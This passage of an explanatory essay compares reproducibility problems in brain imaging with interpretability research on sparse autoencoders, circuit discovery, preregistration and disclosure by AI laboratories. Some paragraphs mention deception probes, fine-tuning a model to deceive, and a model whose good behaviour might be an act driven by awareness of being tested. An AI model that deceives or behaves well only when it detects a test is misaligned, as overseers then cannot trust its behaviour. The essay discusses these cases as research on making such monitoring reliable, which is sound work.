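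One network is enough when the claim is only about that network. A company monitoring its own model is like a surgeon mapping one patient's brain before operating, and it can use as many prompts as it likes. The Spearman–Brown formula can be applied to the number of prompts. If a deception probe's scores for ten versions of a model have an ICC of 0.40 with 50 prompts, the ICC should reach 0.80 with 300. The gain will be smaller if the new prompts come from the same few templates, because their errors will be related.

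Correlations across models have the same problem that Marek and colleagues found in correlations across people. A researcher might ask whether models with a stronger "deception" feature deceive more often, but with 25 models the estimate would be about as uncertain as one from a brain study of 25 people. Models fine-tuned from the same base are also less independent than unrelated volunteers. The researcher could avoid much of this difficulty by studying changes within one model, for example by fine-tuning it to deceive and measuring the feature before and after. As in the study of age and grey matter, a large difference is easier to detect, but a feature that distinguishes an extreme model from its original may not distinguish two ordinary models.

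### Making dictionaries more repeatable

Researchers can't simply average two SAE dictionaries, because their features come in different orders and many have no counterpart. Gerasimov and colleagues instead combined the features that returned most often:

1. Train several SAEs on the same activations from different seeds.
2. Put all their features into one pool, leaving out any feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to one already there.
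3. Calculate how often each feature in the pool reappears across the SAEs.
4. Start a new SAE with the 16,384 most frequent features and train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

The pooled SAE had far fewer unstable features than a standard one and reconstructed GPT-2's activations almost as well. An SAE built from the least frequent features did worse than a randomly initialized one given the same brief training. The pooled SAE scored slightly higher than a standard SAE on automatic explanations (0.850 against 0.818) and on probing with a single feature (0.673 against 0.656). It scored slightly lower on two tests that delete features to remove particular information from the model.

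The main drawback is computation, since a pool of ten SAEs takes ten full training runs. Pooling may also discard the rare features that a safety researcher most wants to find. Song and colleagues found that rare features were the least consistent between seeds, so choosing features by how often they recur favours common ones. Some of the chosen features became less repeatable during the final training, which Gerasimov and colleagues take as a sign that unstable directions help with reconstruction. Anyone who uses this method should measure stability on SAEs outside the pool, because some features will have recurred often within it by luck.

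**Weight regularisation** changes the training of a single SAE. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

In their language-model SAEs, every decoder direction had a fixed length of 1, so the penalty affected only the encoder. Across three seeds on Pythia-70M, the share of working features that matched rose from under 2% to about 35%. But at the setting they studied most closely, the number of working features fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared features grew by a factor only about a tenth as large as the percentages suggest.

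They also tested whether adding a feature's direction to the model's activations changed the model's text as the feature's explanation predicted. The success rate rose from 6.3% without the penalty to 13.0% with it, but these rates count only features with a valid explanation. All 300 sampled features had one without the penalty, compared with 185 of 300 with it. If the unexplained features count as failures, the rate with the penalty is 8%. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not test this by training an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 features.

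Fel and colleagues introduced **archetypal SAEs** for vision models in 2025. Each direction the SAE learns has to be a weighted average of real activations, or close to one, which limits how much SAEs trained from different seeds can differ. Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text activations and could not get competitive reconstructions.

Other changes to training involve a similar trade-off. Gerasimov and colleagues gave more weight to directions in which activations vary little, which made features more stable but reconstruction much worse. In an SAE trained to work with several different numbers of active features, 2.8% of features were unstable, compared with 9.8% in the standard type, but explained variance was lower (0.876 versus 0.892). Pooling avoided most of this loss but required several training runs.

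### Measuring something more stable

Researchers can sometimes get a more repeatable result from the same data by choosing another measure. For example, CEAP often produced more consistent circuits than EAP-IG from the same number of prompts. When SAE features are unstable because several share a small space, researchers can report that space instead of the individual features.

Suppose two SAEs describe the same plane with different pairs of perpendicular directions. One SAE gives an activation the scores 3 and 4, and the other gives it 5 and 0. A researcher who compares single features will find that the SAEs disagree, but the part of the activation that lies in the plane has a length of 5 in both:

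√(3² + 4²) = √(5² + 0²) = 5

However, the length shows only that something in the plane was active, not which direction. One direction might represent a harmless topic and the other a threat. The length is also uninformative for a space as large as the one GPT-2's unstable features occupied, because almost any activation lies partly inside it, so smaller groups of features are more useful.

Reporting the stability of SAE features alongside their explanation scores gives readers a check that the scores don't provide. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but some features still had high explanation scores.

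### Phantoms and networks with known algorithms

Hospital physicists check scanners with phantoms, which are objects such as gel-filled spheres with known shape and contents. If the image of a sphere is distorted or its brightness drifts, the scanner is faulty. But a phantom has no neurons or blood flow, so it can't show whether activity in a brain region reflects fear.

Network researchers can build a more informative phantom because they can choose the algorithm as well as the materials. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The compiled network that Miller and colleagues used came from Tracr. The researcher knows what each component does, so they can check whether a method finds the right ones. However, compiled weights are much tidier than learned ones, so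 a method may succeed on them but fail on a trained model.

InterpBench, a 2024 collection of networks by Gupta and colleagues, is meant to be more realistic. The researchers train each network by swapping activations between runs and rewarding it for responding as a chosen program would. They also penalise any effect on the output from components outside the intended circuit. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network, but the training still imposes a neat design that a language model might never learn.

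MIB, a benchmark that Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, includes an InterpBench network with a known circuit, but most of its tests use ordinary language models, whose circuits are unknown. For these models, it scores circuits by how well they reproduce the model's behaviour. In another set of tests, researchers name a variable in advance, such as the digit carried in addition, and use interventions to check whether a method has located it. SAE features did no better than individual neurons on these tests. This is useful evidence about SAEs, but a high score still depends on the researchers having proposed the right variable.

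A benchmark can mark a valid circuit wrong even when its reference circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed that the right circuit for a compiled network depends on how the researcher removes components. A network may also have valid descriptions that its designers didn't intend. A benchmark should therefore accept any circuit that passes the same intervention tests as the reference circuit.

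### Where more data stops helping

More data can distinguish two explanations only if the explanations predict different results for that data. In the two-pathway example, a million more ordinary prompts would not distinguish circuit {A} from circuit {B}, but intervening on one of the nodes would.

Training SAEs with more random seeds has the same limitation. A combined feature such as "blue square" could appear in every SAE of a certain size and easily qualify for a pooled dictionary, but that wouldn't show whether the network processes colour and shape separately. A direct test would be to change the colour in the network's activations and check whether its output for shape stays the same.

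## Preregistration, shared pipelines and independent re-analysis

Collecting more data does not stop a researcher from trying several analyses and reporting only the one that worked, so neuroimaging researchers have also tried to change how they plan, share and check their studies. In *Scanning the horizon*, Poldrack, Baker and colleagues (2017) recommended several such changes, starting with larger samples. They estimated that the median study in 2015 had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was larger than about 0.75 standard deviations. They also examined high-quality scans of 186 people doing a gambling task. In regions where earlier studies had found activity, only 10% of voxels showed effects above 0.5 standard deviations.

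Researchers who can't scan more people can test fewer brain regions, since fewer tests need a milder correction. But once they have seen the results, they can usually find an earlier paper to justify choosing the region that showed an effect. Poldrack and colleagues call this SHARKing, short for selecting hypothesized areas after the results are known. They recommend limiting a test to a few regions only if the researcher has named them in a public plan.

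### Committing to a plan

To preregister a study, a researcher posts a dated plan in a public archive before collecting data. The plan should state the sample size, the software, the predicted outcomes and the exact brain regions to be analyzed. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before data collection and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. Preregistration lets readers check which choices the researcher made before seeing the results, and a registered report also removes the pressure to get a positive result.

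These benefits depend on researchers following their plans or disclosing any departures. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that Peter Clayson's team checked whether researchers did so in studies of EEG (electrical recordings from the scalp). Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked early preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science*. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses* (2025) covered studies that pool earlier results.

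| Type of study | Studies compared with their plans | Followed the plan completely |
|---|---|---|
| EEG | 92 | 15 |
| Psychology | 27 | 2 |
| Psychology meta-analyses | 100 | 0 |

Claesen and colleagues found undisclosed changes to the exclusion criteria in 12 of the 27 studies and to the statistical analysis in 13, and such changes can alter a result. They had already set aside 11 of 38 plans because they could not reliably identify the final version or because the plan left out basic details. Some deviations are trivial, as when one psychology study planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake and said so. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* gives a better figure, 28%, but it also counts papers that disclosed every deviation. By that standard, the figure for the psychology studies would be 11%.

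Some evidence suggests that preregistration helps. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites research in which preregistered studies reported smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Less selective reporting would produce this pattern, but researchers who choose to preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

Few researchers preregister their analyses, and registered reports are slow. *Variability in Preprocessing and Analysis of the Error‐Related Negativity* found a preregistered analysis plan in 3% of studies from 2020 and 15% of studies from 2025 on one widely used EEG signal. Slides from a 2026 roundtable of the Organization for Human Brain Mapping (OHBM) give a median of three years from submission to acceptance for registered reports at Nature Research journals, and a company may replace an AI model several times in that period.

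### When an experiment costs a dollar

Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration makes little sense for experiments on AI models. Traditional experiments are expensive, which discourages researchers from repeating them until they get the result they want. When an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it.

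Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary. At those prices, 14 independent tests of an effect that doesn't exist would cost $14 and take seven minutes, and the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%. Vaccaro also tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to make estimates close to a number just seen. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick three models that showed the expected effect and present them as a robustness check.

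Vaccaro argues that rerunning a researcher's code reproduces only the published analysis and doesn't reveal the ones the researcher tried and dropped. This is a reply to researchers who think publishing the code is enough, since anyone can rerun an experiment that takes little compute.

Another of Vaccaro's arguments is weaker. Meta-analyses are also very easy to rerun, yet researchers widely endorse PROSPERO, a registry for meta-analysis plans. This shows that a field can accept registration even when analyses are easy to rerun, but not that registration works. All 100 preregistered meta-analyses in the table departed from their plans, mostly without disclosure.

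Vaccaro writes about the behaviour of AI agents, but interpretability researchers can also choose an analysis after seeing its result. A preregistered plan for a circuit study would fix the model version, prompts, ablation method, metric, cut-off and the rule for turning the circuit into a claim. It could also commit the researcher to reporting a whole grid of analyses, as Mahale's plan did. Under Vaccaro's template, the researcher would also report any pilot tests, including how many prompts and models they tried first.

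Preregistration is harder to verify for a network study than for an fMRI study. An fMRI team could hardly scan 100 people in secret before registering its plan, but anyone can run GPT-2 in private and then register the analysis that worked. Researchers who use Vaccaro's template are asked to declare that data collection has not begun, which makes lying riskier but doesn't prevent it. Results on test prompts that another group writes after the registration date would be better evidence that the analysis wasn't chosen to fit the data, because the researcher could not have tried those prompts beforehand.

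The objection that preregistration hampers exploration is more persuasive. One of the OHBM slides says that the most impactful studies never come from the first version of a design. Researchers studying a network's internals often don't know which components to make predictions about. Vaccaro would leave such work unrestricted as long as researchers label it as exploratory. Poldrack and colleagues would too, but they also want researchers to confirm the findings on separate data. Confirmation is much easier with a network than with a brain, because a researcher can explore freely, write down the circuit they found and its predicted effects, and test them on new prompts the same week.

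### Common formats and preprocessing

Laboratories can also reduce arbitrary differences by sharing formats and software. The Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS) is a standard way to organise scan files. *Transparency and Reproducibility in the Neuroimaging of Aging* (Seaman, 2019) explains that BIDS lets researchers use standardised scripts to process and share data. fMRIPrep is a preprocessing program that needs little input from the user.

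The effect of adopting a shared program depends on which program it replaces. *Isolating the sources of pipeline‐variability in group‐level task‐fMRI results* changed only the preprocessing step and found that results with fMRIPrep were closer to those with AFNI's preprocessing than to those with FSL's. *Replicability of Functional Brain Networks* found that estimates of connectivity differed between pipelines, mostly because of NIAK, which is no longer in development. Retiring outdated software might therefore remove much of the disagreement without requiring everyone to use the same program.

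*Reducing Inter-Individual Differences in Task fMRI Preprocessing with OGRE* compared fMRIPrep with two other tools, and the results correlated at 0.79 to 0.85 on average. The paper favours OGRE, one of the other two, because it produced the smallest differences between people. That is an improvement only if the differences it removed were noise, since a study of individuals needs the lasting differences between people.

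Researchers who share the first steps of an analysis still have to choose the later ones, and using ready-made preprocessed data made no clear difference to the 70 teams' verdicts. *Predicting Parkinson’s disease trajectory using clinical and functional MRI features* used fMRIPrep with nearly all its default settings, but its researchers still had to choose a brain template and a further method for removing the effects of movement. Without common tools, preprocessing can vary widely. The EEG review found 163 different combinations of the core preprocessing steps in 202 studies.

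Agreement between laboratories can also come from a shared mistake. Many fMRI researchers used the faulty cluster tests that Eklund and colleagues exposed, so their results could have agreed and still been wrong. Poldrack and colleagues opposed requiring a single workflow, but their reason was that different studies may need different methods.

Most of fMRIPrep's steps have no counterpart in a frozen network, which has no head movement to correct. But a standard like BIDS for recording the weights, prompts, ablation method, metric, cut-off and seed would make it easy to see differences like those Miller and colleagues found between circuit studies, though it would not show which ablation method to use.

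### Showing what falls below the threshold

Brain maps usually leave out every voxel below the significance threshold. *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) recommends **transparent thresholding**, which Allen and colleagues proposed in 2012. Significant voxels appear in full colour with an outline, and the others fade as their statistics get weaker.

In one of Taylor and colleagues' examples, a conventional map of the flanker task shows a single active cluster on the right side of the brain. A reader would probably conclude that only the right side responds. The transparent version also shows a weaker response on the left that just missed the threshold. They also cite a reanalysis of the 70 teams' maps, which found more consistency than the teams' verdicts suggested. But the teams' unthresholded maps also differed considerably, so some of the disagreement was real. Many software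 packages can now draw transparent maps, but most researchers have not adopted them.

Researchers can also share the numbers behind a map, for instance on NeuroVault, so that others can combine results. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the 70 teams' maps in this way.

Circuit discovery has the same problem, because a circuit diagram shows the connections that made the cut-off and omits those that nearly did. If two connections with nearly equal scores swap places across the cut-off in a new sample, the published diagrams will differ even though the full lists of scores are almost identical. The full list is easy to publish, since the scores for all 80,581 connections in Pythia-410M would fit in a file of about a third of a megabyte.

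A full list would not resolve disagreements that arise before the cut-off is applied, and much of the disagreement between the 70 teams arose at that stage. For instance, two circuit studies that use different metrics may score every connection differently.

### A minimum score for stable circuits

Méloux and colleagues recommend that every circuit study report how much the circuit changes when researchers resample the prompts. They suggest using at least 100 bootstrap samples and, tentatively, calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8. Researchers could still publish circuits that score lower, but with a warning. Méloux and colleagues also recommend testing other settings and disclosing when a circuit appears only under particular ones.

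Most of their own circuits would need the warning, since the average in their bootstrap tests was 0.561.

The 0.8 threshold is stricter for small circuits. Two circuits of nine connections that share eight have a Jaccard index of 8/10, which is not above the threshold. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 89 have an index of 89/111, or 0.802, and pass.

An average can also hide a second circuit. Suppose 90 of 100 samples produce one circuit and the other ten all produce a second circuit that shares nothing with the first. Of the 4,950 pairs, 4,050 match perfectly and 900 have no overlap, so the mean score is 0.82. The first circuit would pass, although one sample in ten suggests another mechanism. Méloux and colleagues saw signs of such a split in GPT-2, where some of the distributions had more than one peak. Researchers should therefore publish the distribution of scores as well as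 the mean.

The bar also depends only on whether the same connections reappear. The circuits that Makou and colleagues found in their largest model would fail it even though they work almost equally well, and a search that always returned {A} in the two-pathway example would pass. So a high score is weak evidence that the explanation is right, though a low score is still a good reason to investigate further.

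### Two explanations of one small network

Researchers can also disagree about a network they have analysed in full. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained one-hidden-layer networks to combine the elements of a mathematical group. In one version, the elements are the 120 ways to reorder five items. The network receives two reorderings, a and b, and must name the single reordering, c, that has the same effect as both together.

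They concluded that the network represents each reordering as a matrix, ρ, and combines them by multiplication:

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

It then scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes c. If c is correct, c⁻¹ undoes ab, so ρ(abc⁻¹) is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace. With ordinary 5 × 5 permutation matrices, for example, the trace is the number of items left in their original places, which is 5 for the correct answer and at most 3 for any other.

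Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that neurons sorted the reorderings of five items into sets called cosets, such as the 24 that put a particular item in a particular position. The two inputs to a neuron cancel out when the answer belongs to that neuron's set. With five items and five positions, there are 25 such sets, and knowing which ones contain the answer is enough to identify it. Stander and colleagues wrote that it took extensive effort to work out why the two interpretations differed.

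In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that both earlier papers had missed. The matrices in the first explanation rearrange a small set of vectors that the network has learned, which helps connect those matrices to the cosets in the second explanation.

They tested the explanations by using each one to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. A good explanation should make the proof shorter than checking every input. For the group of 120 reorderings, their own explanation gave a proof that ran three times faster than checking all 14,400 pairs, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. The guarantee was weaker for the other 55%, so either the explanation or the method of proof is still incomplete.

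Preregistration would probably not have prevented this conflict, because each team could have registered and passed its own tests. A shared pipeline probably would not have prevented it either, since the second team had copied the first team's set-up. Progress came when a third team applied the same demanding test to all the explanations.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue for continuous review after publication. It proposes a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms too small for a paper. Users would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, such as running a method on a random network before trusting it, and anyone could challenge them. The platform would also record what each claim depends on. If someone refuted an assumption, the platform would mark the claims that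 rely on it as doubtful and alert the people following those claims.

Lan and colleagues argue that an interpretation needs an audit even if it works in practice, for example in steering a model, because someone still has to define success and check that the benchmark resembles real use. They respond to the concern that standards stifle new ideas by saying that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and they warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality.

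A larger difficulty is that researchers get little credit for checking other people's work. Lan and colleagues hope that public portfolios of reviews will change this, but the platform has no users yet. Ordinary publication took 20 months from the first paper to clarify the disagreement about group operations. That may be too slow for a company deciding whether to release a model, and its model would be far harder to analyse than a network with one hidden layer.

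### What AI laboratories disclose

Independent researchers can check a claim only if they know what it assumes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) audits ten interpretability papers for the assumptions that connect their evidence to a causal explanation. A patching study, for instance, assumes that the intervention does not switch on a normally dormant pathway. None of the papers had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. None included a test that could have shown a core assumption false, though three included a partial check.

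Two of the papers came from Anthropic and used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the second on Claude 3 Sonnet. The audit found that neither stated its assumptions explicitly and that both treated measures such as feature interpretability as support for causal claims. One unstated assumption was that features cannot be split into simpler ones, and Leask and colleagues later found evidence against it.

Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand, and only one person coded them, so the audit doesn't show how common the problem is. They also had two people code 30 papers, but from titles, abstracts and publication details alone, so this second audit can't show what the full papers left out. Neither audit recorded whether researchers had repeated their analyses, used held-out tests or compared their results with null models.

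Readers need all of this information when a company uses a feature as evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a company turns down a feature labelled "awareness of being tested", finds that the model still behaves well, and concludes that the good behaviour was not an act. The feature might be missing from an SAE trained with another seed, and the company might have chosen the feature with the same prompts it later used in the test. If turning down random features has the same effect, readers can learn little about awareness of testing from the result. The company would have to run these checks itself and publish the results, or give independent researchers the access to do so.
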